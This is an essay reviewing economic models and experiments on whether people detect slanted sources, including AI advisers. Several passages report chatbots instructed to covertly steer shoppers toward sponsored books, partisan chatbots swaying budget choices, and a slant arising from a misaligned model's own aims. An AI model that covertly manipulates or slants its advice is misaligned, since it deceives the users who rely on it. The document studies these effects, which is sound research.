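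Readers are being reasonable when they judge an outlet's quality by whether its reports match what they already believe. For example, a reader might be 80% sure that a claim is true, and think an outlet is equally likely to be good (right 95% of the time) or poor (right 60% of the time). A good outlet would report that the claim is false with probability 0.2 × 0.95 + 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.23, and a poor one with probability 0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.44. If the outlet reports that the claim is false, her confidence that it is good falls from 50% to 0.23/(0.23 + 0.44), or 34%. If it reports that the claim is true, her confidence rises to 58%.

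When a good outlet finds evidence against the claim, the claim is false in 83% of cases (0.19/0.23). Publishing that evidence still hurts the outlet's reputation, while keeping quiet or reporting the opposite doesn't. The reader judges outlets by her own beliefs, so if those beliefs are slanted, she will reward outlets that share the slant.

The incentive changes if the truth comes out later. If the claim turns out to be false, the reader's confidence in the outlet that said so rises to 0.95/1.55, or 61%, while her confidence in an outlet that called it true would fall to 11%. Gentzkow and Shapiro therefore predict less slant where readers get independent evidence of what happened. They also predict that competition between separately owned outlets can reduce slant, and they present empirical evidence consistent with both predictions. In their model, slant can arise even when it makes everyone,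 including the outlets, worse off.

### Whether the cover lasts

In theory, an opportunist cannot pass as honest but mistaken for ever. Cripps, Mailath and Samuelson (2003), in *Imperfect Monitoring and Impermanent Reputations*, studied games in which one long-lived player meets a succession of short-lived ones, who see only noisy signals of what she has done. She is either committed to a fixed behaviour, such as honesty, or does whatever pays best. They proved that if a self-interested player would depart from the committed behaviour when everyone expects it of her, the others will almost surely learn eventually which type she is.

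The proof works by contradiction. Suppose listeners never work out whether an opportunistic adviser is honest. Since they see an endless series of signals, they can remain unsure only if he produces true and false statements in the same proportions as an honest adviser. He must therefore have become honest in practice, and they must have come to trust him. But by then their opinion has settled, and one more false statement would hardly change it. He gains by lying, so he lies, which contradicts the conclusion that he had become honest. The small effects of repeated lies on the listeners' opinion add up and expose him.

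Noise therefore hurts the opportunist in the long run, because he is always tempted to tell one more lie when listeners can't spot each one immediately. If they could, the threat of exposure could keep him honest permanently, and his good reputation could last.

This is consistent with Benabou and Laroque, although it seems to contradict them. Both papers assume that the adviser's type never changes and that listeners can see his whole record, and Cripps and colleagues point out that Benabou and Laroque's journalist also reveals himself eventually. "Never fully found out" is true at any particular date, because an honest adviser with bad luck could have produced the same record, however poor. In the example with *p* = 0.8, suspicion passes 95% after about 129 statements and 99.9% after about 228. It never reaches 100%, but Cripps and colleagues' theorem shows that it approaches 100% in the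 long run.

The opportunist may not mind being exposed so late. If he values each round 2% less than the one before, the first 129 rounds account for about 93% of the value he places on all rounds. Someone who wants to protect listeners needs to know how much damage he can do before they catch him, and the theorem does not limit that damage.

A bad record doesn't always end an adviser's influence, either. Mathevet and colleagues consider a health agency that wants people to take precautions all the time, while people want to take them only when the risk is high. Suppose the risk is high in a quarter of all periods. If the agency warns in every dangerous period and also in a third of the safe ones, half its warnings are false, and people still have just enough reason to obey. Mathevet and colleagues found that a very patient agency, in the equilibrium that suits it best, will warn falsely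 at almost exactly this rate for a long time. People learn after each warning whether it was true, but they keep obeying because the advice is still worth following.

Cripps and colleagues also suggest that uncertainty about an adviser could last if something keeps renewing it, such as the possibility that his type changes over time. Replacing the model behind a chatbot may renew a user's uncertainty in this way, since her experience with the old version is a weaker guide to the new one.

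### What a chatbot's user lacks

The listener in these models learns the truth after every statement, which is her most important advantage over someone who uses a chatbot. A user who asks a chatbot whether a politician's claim is accurate usually doesn't know, and she may never find out. If she learns the truth about one in ten answers, selected at random, she needs about 1,290 answers from the *p* = 0.8 opportunist instead of 129. Checking only the answers that surprise her is worse, because she will miss the errors that fit her views.

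In the model, the listener also remembers the whole record or can look it up. Chatbot users see only their own conversations, and few keep a tally. Someone who remembers only the last ten answers will typically recall three false answers and seven true ones. Her suspicion will be about 13%, however many years she has used the chatbot. Cripps and colleagues' theorem does not apply to her, because it requires evidence to accumulate indefinitely.

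She must also know how often an honest adviser would be wrong. An opportunist with *p* = 0.8 makes true statements 68% of the time, and so does an honest adviser whose information is right 68% of the time. She can't tell them apart by counting right and wrong answers, however many she sees. Cripps and colleagues rule this problem out by assuming that different behaviour produces different frequencies of signals. But if the adviser favours one side, she can still expose him with the sign test.

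Finally, she has to consider a slant possible before she sees any evidence. Bayes' rule multiplies her initial odds, so if they are zero, they stay at zero. If she starts with a 1% probability of a slant instead of 10%, the eight falsehoods in 25 statements raise it to only 2.7%. All of this describes an ideal reasoner. Laboratory experiments have tested how far real people learn about sources in this way.

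Bayes' rule uses only the frequencies of different errors, so random errors hide an unintended slant just as well as a deliberate one. Version one of the fact-checking chatbot makes errors in A's favour twice as often as an unslanted chatbot with the same error rate, so one such error raises a 10% suspicion of slant to 18%, and ten raise it to 99%. Version two makes them only 1.2 times as often, so one error in A's favour raises the suspicion to 11.8%, and ten errors that split six to four in A's favour raise it to 12%. These figures are the same whether the slant comes from a developer's instructions, the training data or a misaligned model's own aims.

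Whether a slant is deliberate affects how easy it is to measure and reduce. An opportunist lies less when a lie would hurt him most, and he may stop altogether while someone is checking. An accidental slant doesn't change in these situations, so an auditor can measure it by asking more questions. But the fear of losing a good reputation, which restrains the opportunist for a while, doesn't reduce a slant that the chatbot's makers don't know about.

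## Laboratory tests of whether people can learn that a source is slanted

An ideal listener who learns the truth after every statement will eventually detect a slant. Schulz, Streicher and colleagues tested how well ordinary people do this in *Mechanisms of mistrust* (2025). They asked US adults to imagine living on a planet with two kinds of policy, green and blue. In each round, one policy was better, with green and blue equally likely. Participants saw how five experts from a news station had voted, then moved a slider between "100% sure green" and "100% sure blue". They earned more if their confidence was well placed.

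Participants spent 28 rounds with each of four stations. They knew a station might be uninformative or biased, but not which kinds they would get. Each expert voted independently, with the following chances of picking the better policy.

| Station | When blue was better | When green was better |
|---|---|---|
| Helpful | 75% | 75% |
| Random | 50% | 50% |
| Inverted | 25% | 25% |
| Slanted towards blue | 90% | 50% |

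The slanted station gets 30% of its votes wrong, not much more than the helpful station's 25%, but most of its errors favour blue. Its experts cast 140 votes in 28 rounds, of which about 35 wrongly favour blue and 7 wrongly favour green. That is a slant of 20 points, five times the fact-checking chatbot's 4 points.

### Measuring whether people allow for the slant

A blue vote from the helpful station should multiply a participant's odds on blue by 0.75/0.25, or 3, and a green vote should divide them by 3. If the experts split three to two for blue, the odds are 3 to 1 and she should be 75% sure of blue. At the slanted station, a blue vote multiplies the odds by 0.9/0.5, or 1.8, while a green vote divides them by 0.5/0.1, or 5. The same three-to-two split gives odds of 1.8³/5², or 0.23, so she should be only 19% sure of blue. A narrow majority for blue at this station is evidence for green,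 because its experts would normally have voted more heavily for a good blue policy.

After the 28 rounds, participants judged every possible split, from no blue votes to five, without feedback. Schulz and colleagues summarised each person's answers with a line:

log-odds of blue = intercept + slope × (blue votes − 2.5)

The slope measures how strongly someone follows the votes. It is positive if she follows them, zero if she ignores them and negative if she believes the opposite of what they indicate. The intercept measures which way she would lean if the votes were evenly split. Someone who knew the stations would have a slope of 2.2 for both the helpful and the slanted one, because swapping a green vote for a blue one multiplies the odds by 9 for both stations. Her intercept would be 0 for the helpful station and −2.55 for the slanted one. A participant can therefore learn how much to rely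 on the slanted station's votes and still miss the slant.

In the first experiment, 123 participants saw after every round which policy was better. They learned to follow the helpful station, give the random one little weight and lean at least slightly against the inverted one's advice. For the slanted station, their average intercept was about half a between-participant standard deviation below zero. When its experts split three to two for blue, the average participant was close to 50% sure that blue was better, about halfway between no correction and full correction.

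Individual results were weaker than the average suggests. Most participants' intercepts for the slanted station fell within the range of their intercepts for the other three, and Schulz and colleagues conclude that only a few people learned the slant. Someone who follows the slanted station's majority picks the better policy 75% of the time. Choosing blue only when there are at least four blue votes raises that to 87%.

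### When the feedback is noisy too

A separate group of 111 participants never learned the truth. Instead, after each round they saw the votes of an "independent council" of five experts, who were each right 75% of the time. Participants knew the council's accuracy. Its majority is right in about 90% of rounds, so it is a good standard for comparison, with some random error.

These participants still distinguished the helpful station from the random and inverted ones, though less sharply. But their average intercept for the slanted station did not differ significantly from zero. The reported figures imply a shift of 0.04 standard deviations in the right direction, with a 95% interval from about 0.15 in the wrong direction to 0.22 in the right one. If participants varied about as much as in the first experiment, this interval rules out a shift as large as the earlier group's, so a small sample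 does not explain the result.

An ideal learner would have largely avoided this failure. Schulz and colleagues simulated a Bayesian learner with no preconceptions and found that noisy feedback barely reduced its accuracy, while people fell further behind it. They compared people with this learner on accuracy and slope but not on the intercept, though simple arithmetic suggests that the slant was detectable. The slanted station casts an average of 98 of its 140 votes for blue, while the council, voting on the same policies, casts about 70 of its 140 for blue. The difference averages one vote per round, with a standard deviation of about 1.4, so after 28 rounds it is nearly four standard errors from zero. A statistician who only compared the two tallies would detect the slant more than 90% of the time. The council's mistakes don't prevent this, because they favour each colour equally often.

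So participants did not extract information that was available to them. Schulz and colleagues also fitted a Bayesian model to each participant, allowing for initial trust and forgetting, and the fitted model showed little shift in the intercept either. The fits suggested that participants initially expected experts to be right 68% of the time, compared with 60% in the first experiment. When the evidence was harder to use, participants may have fallen back on a general belief that sources are helpful.

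Schulz and colleagues add that a slanted source is the hardest kind to learn about, because people have to track two accuracy rates. Someone who tracks only one will estimate the slanted station's accuracy at 70% and the helpful one's at 75%, and see little reason to treat them differently. In both experiments, participants trusted the slanted station a little less than the helpful one and much more than the random one.

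This is good evidence that a noisy yardstick can keep people from noticing a slant that a statistician would still detect. It is weaker evidence about the effect of noise in the source itself, since the slanted station's random error was the same in both experiments.

### Slanted price estimates

In *Biased Misinformation Distorts Beliefs*, Vidal-Perez, Dolan and Moran asked 200 people to run an imaginary art gallery. In each round, a participant chose one of two paintings to sell, and an art agency estimated how much it would sell for. Favourable agencies overestimated by $3 on average, unfavourable ones underestimated by $3, and neutral ones were right on average. Every agency's estimates also had random error with a standard deviation of $3.

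Participants knew that agencies might estimate too high or too low. They dealt with two agencies at a time. For the first 24 rounds (12 per agency), they saw the true selling price beside the estimate, and for the next 48 they saw only the estimate. After each phase, 188 of the participants said whether each agency's estimates tended to be above, below or around the true price.

Participants were right about 71% of unfavourable agencies, 69% of favourable ones and 62% of neutral ones, where guessing would give 33%. The task was easier than it would have been with unadjusted random errors, because the experimenters had made each agency's average error in the first phase exactly −$3, $0 or +$3. Anyone who averaged the 12 differences would have classified every agency correctly, so the mistakes must have come from attention, memory or mental arithmetic rather than bad luck in the sample.

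The 62% also means that participants saw a slant in 38% of the agencies that had none. False alarms were even more common in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026), where judges reported bias in 49–61% of manipulated debates and in 49% of untouched ones. To allow for false alarms, Vidal-Perez and colleagues separately estimated participants' general readiness to call agencies slanted and their sensitivity, which is the ability to tell slanted agencies from neutral ones. Sensitivity was well above zero, so participants had learned something about which agencies were slanted.

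Some of what participants had learned faded once they could no longer see the true prices. Classification accuracy fell by the equivalent of five or six percentage points between the first phase and the second. Participants also began to see neutral agencies as slanted in the opposite direction from their partners, so a neutral agency paired with a favourable one looked unfavourable. There was no significant sign of this while the true prices were visible.

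Vidal-Perez and colleagues trace the illusion to corrections that were too small. They used participants' choices to estimate how much each person adjusted the agencies' figures. Relative to neutral agencies, participants took an average of $1.90 off favourable estimates and added $0.95 to unfavourable ones, a difference in size that was not statistically significant. Both corrections should have been $3. Suppose a participant takes $1.90 off a favourable agency's estimates, leaving them $1.10 too high. If half her estimates of a painting come from this agency and half from a neutral one, she will overvalue the painting by about 55 cents. The neutral agency's estimates will then seem 55 cents too low, and she may think that agency is at fault.

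Participants had little incentive to correct fully for the agencies' slants. Their bonuses depended on choosing paintings well, and a slant hardly affected which painting looked best because it raised or lowered all of an agency's estimates alike. Vidal-Perez and colleagues calculated that people would have earned slightly more by ignoring the slants. Yet participants worked so hard at learning them that they chose paintings less accurately when they could see the true prices than when they couldn't. Perhaps people want to know whether a source is slanted even when knowing doesn't earn them more, which counts against the idea that they don't care about errors.

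In both studies, however, participants were warned that sources might be biased, and the slant was large compared with the noise. An agency's slant equals one standard deviation of its random error. Version two of the fact-checking chatbot has a slant of only 0.09 standard deviations. Testing people on a slant that small would take about 970 answers per person, or eight hours at 30 seconds per answer.

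### What people do with a slant they know about

Noticing a slant is useful only if people then allow for it sensibly. In *Source Credibility in Social Judgment*, Birnbaum and Stegner (1979) told participants about the slant, so they did not have to notice it themselves. Participants estimated the worth of used cars from a standard list price and the opinion of someone who had inspected the car. That person was a friend of the buyer, a friend of the seller or independent, and could be an ordinary driver, someone with some training in car repair or an expert mechanic.

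Birnbaum and Stegner compared three accounts of how people combine an adviser's estimate with what they know about his bias and expertise. In the first, people form a judgement and then adjust it for bias by a fixed amount, whatever the adviser's expertise. In the second, they treat the bias as a separate piece of information, which matters less as the adviser's expertise grows. In the third, they correct the estimate for bias and then give the corrected figure more weight if the adviser is an expert. Only the third account predicts that bias will matter more when the adviser is an expert, and Birnbaum and Stegner found that it did.

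Suppose the list price is $500 and the seller's friend says $700, which a participant corrects to $600 to allow for his slant. If the friend is a mechanic, she might give his figure a weight of 3 against 2 for the list price, so the correction lowers her answer by $60, from $620 to $560. If he is an ordinary driver, with a weight of 1 against 2, the same correction lowers her answer by about $33. It is sensible for her answer to change less when the adviser is less reliable, because she gives his figure less weight.

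Expertise in this study means how closely an adviser's reports track the truth, so a less expert adviser is roughly a noisier one. Birnbaum and Stegner therefore varied slant and something close to noise independently. But participants read descriptions of both, so the results show how people use knowledge of a slant, not whether noise stops them from learning about it.

People handle known slants less well when they must choose between sources. In *How Do People Choose Between Biased Information Sources?*, Charness, Oprea and Yuksel (2018) asked 344 people to guess whether a ball drawn from an urn was green or orange. Before guessing, participants chose one of two computerised advisers with opposite slants, knowing exactly how often each adviser would give each answer.

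For example, 80% of the balls might be green. The adviser slanted towards green always identifies a green ball correctly but calls an orange ball green 30% of the time. Someone who follows its advice is wrong only when it calls an orange ball green, which happens in 6% of cases (0.2 × 0.3). The adviser slanted towards orange always identifies an orange ball correctly but calls a green ball orange 30% of the time. Even when it says "orange", the ball is more likely to be green, because green balls called orange make up 24% of all cases and orange balls only 20%. The best guess is therefore always green, which is right 80% of the time, the same as with no adviser.

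The answer reverses if advisers never lie but sometimes stay silent. Suppose 80% of the balls are green, and one adviser reveals 70% of green balls and 30% of orange ones, while the other reveals 30% of green balls and 70% of orange ones. Someone who guesses green whenever she hears nothing will be wrong 14% of the time with the first adviser and 6% with the second, so she should choose the second, who is slanted against what she already believes.

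Participants chose the better adviser 64% of the time when advisers could lie and 52% when they could stay silent, where guessing would give 50%. They chose correctly 89% of the time in control questions in which one adviser was plainly more informative, so they had understood the task. People who always picked the adviser that leaned towards their own expectation were as common as people who always chose correctly. Participants had no political attachment to the colour of a ball, so Charness and colleagues attribute the mistakes to faulty reasoning. Many participants explained their mistaken rule as a good strategy.

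A reader could thus know precisely how two newspapers are slanted and still pick the less useful one. She may also overvalue balance. Llorente-Saguer, Oliveros and Zultan (2023) found in *Beyond Value* that people prefer sources with symmetric errors and overestimate how useful those sources are.

### The missing experiment

No published experiment appears to have varied a source's random error, held its slant fixed and asked people whether they noticed the slant. Schulz and colleagues varied the noise in the feedback, and Vidal-Perez and colleagues gave every source the same noise. *Navigating AI Errors* (2026) notes that little research has compared different patterns of AI errors. *When noise mitigates bias in human–algorithm decision-making* combines nine levels of slant in advice with three levels of noise, but simulates the people who receive the advice.

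The closest match with human participants comes from research on movement. In one experiment in *A software tool for at-home measurement of sensorimotor adaptation*, people aimed a cursor at a target while the computer rotated the cursor's path. The rotation was always 30° for one group. For a second group, of 26 people, it also averaged 30° but varied from trial to trial with a standard deviation of 12°. The second group learned more slowly and compensated less by the end (*p* = 0.021).

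The researchers then told participants to move straight to the target without seeing the cursor. Any compensation that remained was automatic, and the researchers attributed the rest to deliberate aiming. Deliberate aiming was also weaker in the group with the variable rotation (*p* = 0.028). This result is more relevant here, because people who deliberately aim away from the target have presumably noticed that something is pushing the cursor one way.

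The finding about automatic learning has a simpler explanation. *Perturbation Variability Does Not Influence Implicit Sensorimotor Adaptation* (Wang, Avraham and colleagues, 2024) points out that the automatic response grows with error size when errors are small but levels off when they are large. A mixture of small and large errors therefore produces less correction than a constant error of the same average size, even if noise doesn't change the learner's sensitivity. This explanation doesn't cover deliberate aiming. Correcting one's own hand is also very different from judging a newspaper, and because the experiment had no group with variable rotations that averaged zero, it can't show how often people would suspect a slant that isn't there.

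*Beyond Accuracy* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) found a similar effect with an AI adviser that made mistakes on certain objects, such as small circles. People found it easier to learn when to overrule the adviser if it always failed on those objects than if it failed on them only sometimes. They were learning which objects the adviser got wrong rather than which side its errors favoured.

*Private Noise and Public Error in Collective Information Acquisition* (2026), by contrast, reports that estimates leaned less when noise was added. Participants made repeated estimates while learning from one another, and their estimates leaned in one direction. The lean averaged 10.6° in rounds 2 to 5 when the experimenters added noise to what participants took in from others, compared with 15.2° without noise. Noise may sometimes stop people from settling on a shared mistake. But this study measured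 participants' own errors, not whether they noticed anyone else's.

The art-gallery task would need only small changes to fill the gap. Each agency would overestimate by $3 on average or not at all, and its random error would have a standard deviation of either $3 or $6. With 12 estimates from each agency, a $3 slant would be 3.5 standard errors from zero for the less noisy agencies but only 1.7 for the noisier ones, so even a statistician would do worse with the noisier ones. A second set of participants should therefore see 48 estimates from each noisier agency, which would bring the slant back to 3.5 standard errors. If they still missed it more often, noise would be hiding the slant for some reason other than weaker statistical evidence. All the estimates would have to stay on the screen, since people might otherwise miss the slant only because 48 numbers are harder to remember than 12.

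Half of each group could compare the estimates with true prices and half with a second, unslanted but imprecise valuation. That would show whether noise in the source and noise in the valuation used to check it do more harm together than separately. Detecting a fall in correct classifications from 70% to 60% takes about 350 independent judgements per condition. The 188 people who classified agencies for Vidal-Perez and colleagues made 2,256 judgements in each of the two phases. Judgements by the same person are not independent, so the experimenter would need more than 350 per condition, but a simple comparison of two noise levels would probably not need more than 188 participants.

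## Whether users notice slanted AI advice, and whether errors put them on guard

The people who judged invented news stations and art agencies knew that some of their sources might be biased. Someone who asks an AI for a diagnosis or a book recommendation has less reason to look for a slant. In most experiments on AI advice, participants didn't know that the adviser was slanted, and the researchers asked them only afterwards whether they had noticed anything.

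### Advice about moving dots

In Glickman and Sharot's experiment with moving dots, each participant watched 100 dots for one second and estimated what percentage were moving to the right. She then decided how to weight her estimate against the algorithm's, and saw the algorithm's figure only afterwards. She couldn't copy it, so any upward drift in her own estimates had to come from earlier trials.

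The slanted and noisy algorithms were about equally inaccurate, but only the slanted one shifted people's own estimates. After 30 trials, it had shifted them by 1.5 points relative to the noisy one, or about 6% of the algorithm's slant. A separate group of 50 people did five blocks of trials with the slanted algorithm. Their estimates drifted by 5 points on average, and the drift grew by about a point per block.

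Participants in the main experiment also rated how much each algorithm had influenced them, from 1 to 7. They rated the accurate algorithm more than a point higher than either of the others. The slanted algorithm's rating was only about 0.2 points above the noisy one's, and the 95% interval for the difference, from −0.05 to 0.52, includes zero. So participants sensed that two of the algorithms were worse than the third, but they hardly distinguished the slanted one, which had shifted their estimates, from the noisy one, which hadn't.

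People would give such ratings if they tracked how far an adviser missed but not in which direction. Yet they had enough information to see the direction. The experimenters didn't reveal the true percentages, but participants saw the algorithm's figure beside their own, which was typically about 15 points too high or too low. With errors of that size, the slanted algorithm's figure would be higher than the participant's in about 25 of 30 trials, and the noisy algorithm's in about 15. Participants could have told the algorithms apart by counting how often the algorithm's figure was higher than their own.

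However, Glickman and Sharot asked about influence and accuracy, not about whether an algorithm leaned to one side, so some participants may have noticed the slant and drifted toward it anyway. The slanted algorithm also never gave a figure that was too low, so the experiment can't show whether errors in both directions would have hidden its slant.

### A slant that grew in training

Random error can also enlarge a slant before it reaches users. This happened when Glickman and Sharot trained their image classifier on random labels with a slight lean towards "sad". Human labels had a similar but smaller effect. Fifty people judged 5,000 groups of faces, were right 63% of the time and leaned 3 points towards "sad". A classifier trained on their answers leaned 15 points towards "sad".

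Another 50 people judged 300 groups of faces, seeing the classifier's verdict after each answer. Before they saw any of its verdicts, they called 49.9% of groups sad. In the last block of trials with the classifier, their first answer was "sad" 61.4% of the time. When the experimenters presented the same classifier as a human partner, the figure was 55.3%, so people adopted more of the slant when they believed it came from an AI.

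The noise that enlarged this slant was in the training labels, which users could not see. They saw only the finished classifier, which made fewer errors than the people it had learned from but had a larger slant.

### Chatbots that push sponsored books

Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, asked people directly whether they had noticed a slant. They had 2,012 regular readers of e-books choose a book from a catalogue, using either a search page or a chatbot based on one of five leading models of the time. A random fifth of the books were "sponsored", so these were no better than the rest on average. Participants used one of five versions of the shop:

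- a search page that listed sponsored books first
- a chatbot that showed sponsored books first but described every book neutrally
- a chatbot with instructions to persuade people to choose sponsored books
- the same persuasive chatbot, with a warning beforehand and "Sponsored" labels on the books
- a persuasive chatbot with instructions to hide what it was doing

Afterwards, participants said whether they had noticed any bias or promotion and, if so, which books the system had favoured. The detection score in the table is the share of the books they named that were sponsored. Participants who had noticed nothing scored zero.

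| Version | Chose a sponsored book | Reported bias | Detection score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search page | 22.4% | 11.7% | 2.9% |
| Neutral chatbot | 26.8% | 10.7% | 3.6% |
| Persuasive chatbot | 61.2% | 22.3% | 17.9% |
| Persuasive, with labels | 55.5% | 39.9% | 35.1% |
| Persuasive, hidden | 40.7% | 14.6% | 9.5% |

The scores are low mainly because few people reported any bias. Those who did were usually right about the details. In the group with the openly persuasive chatbot, 80% of the books they named were sponsored.

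The study had no shop without sponsored books, so it couldn't measure a true false-alarm rate. The nearest substitute is the neutral chatbot, although it did put sponsored books first. If the 10.7% of its users who reported bias are counted as false alarms, the openly persuasive chatbot's 22.3% gives a sensitivity (d′) of about 0.48. Someone with that sensitivity who had used both chatbots could pick out the persuasive one about 63% of the time, compared with 50% by guessing. For the chatbot that hid its persuasion, d′ is about 0.19 and the figure is 55%. Its users reported bias only 4 percentage points more often than the neutral chatbot's users, a difference that could be due to chance.

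None of this was due to random error in the advice. The openly persuasive chatbots used superlatives or emotional language 96 percentage points more often for sponsored books than for the others. They also wrote 67 more words about each sponsored book and often attached caveats to its rivals. An auditor who compared the descriptions side by side would have seen the pattern in a few minutes. But each description on its own reads like ordinary enthusiasm, and a shopper doesn't know how an unpaid chatbot would have described the book. A slant can therefore go unnoticed without any noise to hide it, so an experimenter who finds that users missed a slant in a noisy source can't assume that the noise hid it.

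The labels roughly doubled the detection score, but even with a warning and labels, six in ten participants reported no bias. Some may have thought that openly disclosed promotion doesn't count as bias. Salvi and colleagues suggest that people saw the labels without connecting them to the chatbot's arguments. The rise may overstate how much better people became at telling a persuasive chatbot from a neutral one, because a warning could make them more willing to report bias in either. Measuring that would have required a neutral chatbot with the same warning and labels.

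### Partisan chatbots

Political slant may be easier to recognise. In *Biased AI can Influence Political Decision-Making* (2024), Fisher, Feng and colleagues had about 300 Democrats and Republicans talk to a liberal, conservative or neutral chatbot. Participants gave opinions on obscure political topics and divided a city's spare money between education, welfare, public safety and veterans. Of those who used a slanted chatbot, 64% of Democrats and 67% of Republicans said it was likely or definitely biased.

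How impressive that is depends on how many people said the same about the neutral chatbot. If half did, users shown both chatbots could pick out the slanted one only about 61% of the time; if a tenth did, about 88%.

The chatbots swayed people in both parties. Democrats who used the conservative one cut education's share of the budget by an average of 5.7 percentage points and raised veterans' share by 5.5. Fisher and colleagues then checked whether people who had recognised the slant were swayed less. They found no significant difference on either task and concluded that recognising the slant did not protect people. Their sample is too small to establish this, since only about 200 participants used a slanted chatbot and these were divided by party and by the chatbot's politics. The test could easily have missed a moderate reduction. Participants who said they knew more about AI were swayed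 less on some measures. Fisher and colleagues report that some earlier studies of slanted autocomplete, in which an AI suggests words as people write, found an influence on users and others found none.

People can also become suspicious of a slanted assistant that is helping them. *Biased AI Improves Human Decision-Making But Reduces Trust* reports randomised trials in which 2,500 people evaluated information with the help of politically varied versions of GPT-4o. Those with partisan assistants performed better and engaged more than those with neutral ones, especially when the assistant disagreed with them. But participants gave the partisan assistants too little credit and the neutral ones too much. This gap between credit and performance closed when participants had two assistants whose slants lay on either side of their own views. A visible slant seems to have put these people on guard,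 and they thought harder as a result. A visible error might not have the same effect, because users can't tell from an error which side to be wary of.

### Errors that users could see

To test whether errors make people more careful, researchers need an adviser whose mistakes users can recognise. In *Machine learning systems as mentors in human learning*, Vicente, Matute and colleagues (2025) built one for 86 medical students, who diagnosed an invented disease from images of tissue. Each image contained dark and light cells, and the diagnosis depended only on which colour was more common. A simulated AI advised half the students on the first 60 images.

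The AI was right about 50 images and wrong about the other ten, all of which had 40% dark cells and 60% light ones. Its mistakes always went the same way. For example, if mostly light cells meant that the patient was healthy, it called all ten patients ill. It resembled version one of the fact-checking chatbot, but it was wrong in 17% of cases instead of 4%.

Students without the AI misdiagnosed only 1% of the ten images, so the correct answer was easy to see. Students with the AI misdiagnosed 35%. The researchers then switched the AI off and showed both groups new images. The students who had used it still misdiagnosed 26% of the 40/60 images, compared with 1% in the other group. The slant also spread to images with equal numbers of dark and light cells, which have no correct answer and on which the AI had never given advice. Students who had used the AI chose its mistaken diagnosis for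 these images 76% of the time, compared with 39% for the others.

These students had seen ten mistakes they could recognise, and they trusted medical AI no less than the students who had received no advice. Those who made the most errors with the AI also tended to rate it as the most helpful. Still, the students as a group rejected the AI's wrong advice about two thirds of the time, so many of them must have caught individual mistakes, as the rival prediction requires. This did not stop the slant from spreading through the group.

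Knowing how often the AI was wrong didn't prevent this either. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, Vicente and Matute (2026) gave the same task to 175 university students. One group heard nothing about the AI's accuracy, a second heard that 80% of its recommendations were correct, and a third heard that 20% were wrong. At the end, all three groups estimated its error rate, which was 16.7%.

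| What participants heard | Estimated error rate | Errors on the slanted images |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 22% | 29% |
| "80% correct" | 35% | 20% |
| "20% wrong" | 27% | 13% |

The group with the most accurate idea of the AI's error rate made the most errors on the images where its advice was slanted. Knowing the error rate couldn't have shown them what to correct, because the rate is the same whichever way the errors go. Vicente and Matute didn't ask participants which images the AI had got wrong or whether its mistakes leaned towards "ill" or "healthy", so we can't tell whether people noticed the errors but missed their direction.

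### Losing trust in an algorithm

Research on how people react to an algorithm's mistakes predates today's chatbots. In 2015, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey used the term "algorithm aversion" for people wrongly avoiding algorithms after seeing them err. In 2019, Logg, Minson and Moore used "algorithm appreciation" for people preferring an algorithm's judgement to a person's. Both terms concern how much people rely on an algorithm, which doesn't show whether they know which way it is slanted.

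The timing of errors may explain part of the disagreement. Vicente and Matute cite studies in which people who saw an AI fail at the outset followed its advice less from then on. To prevent this, their experiment and that of Vicente and colleagues included no wrong recommendations in the first ten images. This was reasonable for studying how a slant spreads, but it makes both experiments weak tests of whether errors put people on guard. A chatbot that is wrong in 20% of its answers would average two errors in its first ten. Its users might lose trust in it before they had seen enough errors to learn their direction.

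An experimenter could test this by varying when the errors occur and asking participants how often the adviser erred and in which direction. If early errors made participants rely on the adviser less but didn't improve their answers about direction, the errors would have made them warier of the source but no better informed about its slant.

### Warnings with and without a direction

Warnings alone can put people on guard. In Vicente and Matute's first experiment, participants who heard that 20% of recommendations were wrong made fewer than half as many errors on the slanted images as those who heard no warning, although the difference was statistically clear only in the second half of the assisted phase. The second experiment, with 198 people, used a general warning that AI systems "are not infallible" and can be biased. While participants had the AI's help, the error rate on the slanted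 images was about 30% without the warning and 17% with it. After the AI was gone, the rates were about 28% and 14%. In a third experiment, warned users of the AI still made more errors than people who had worked without it.

None of these messages stated the direction of the slant, but people didn't need to know it because they could compare each recommendation with the image in front of them. A person who looked more carefully would correct the slanted errors along with any others. A user who asks a chatbot about economic policy has no such image to check the answer against.

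DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, tested warnings in that harder setting. Each of their 2,144 American participants believed at least one claim that most academic economists reject, such as that tax cuts pay for themselves. Participants discussed the claim with ChatGPT, which had instructions to argue for the economists' view without making up evidence. Before the conversation, they saw one of the following:

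- no warning
- an undirected warning that AI systems may still be biased despite efforts to make them balanced
- a warning that ChatGPT's training data leaned towards the other party's side
- the same warning, with facts that linked OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, to the other party and a photograph of him with one of its leaders

Without a warning, agreement with the mistaken claim fell by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4. The undirected warning made no detectable difference (an estimated 0.017 standard deviations, with a 95% interval from about −0.10 to 0.13). The shorter warning about the other party reduced persuasion by 23% and the longer one by 28%. Most people in every group later remembered correctly whether they had read about a bias and which one, so the undirected warning's lack of detectable effect wasn't due to nobody reading it.

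The directed warnings seem to have made people argue more. After the longer warning, participants wrote more and pushed back harder, but they were no more dismissive of what ChatGPT wrote. This fits the rival prediction that people on guard will examine advice more closely. But ChatGPT was arguing for the view of most economists, so greater resistance left more people with a mistaken belief. Without a warning, 34% of participants gave up that belief entirely, compared with 22% after the longer warning.

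Participants may have corrected for the slant they had read about, or they may simply have trusted ChatGPT less. Take the case of a Republican who believes that rent control improves the supply of affordable housing, and who reads that ChatGPT leans left. If ChatGPT then argues against rent control, it is arguing against its supposed slant. She should find the argument more convincing than she would have without the warning, just as an endorsement means more from a newspaper that usually backs the other side. If ChatGPT instead argues that tax cuts don't pay for themselves, she should discount the argument.

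DiGiuseppe and Robison compared participants whose mistaken belief matched their party's usual position with those whose belief went against it. The warnings reduced persuasion in both groups, which suggests that people lowered their trust in ChatGPT whatever it was arguing. The evidence is indirect, because the groups were smaller than the full sample and some participants may not have known which party favours which policy. Hostility to the other party could also explain some of the reduction. The experiment didn't include a warning that ChatGPT favoured the participant's own party, which would have helped separate hostility from doubts about accuracy.

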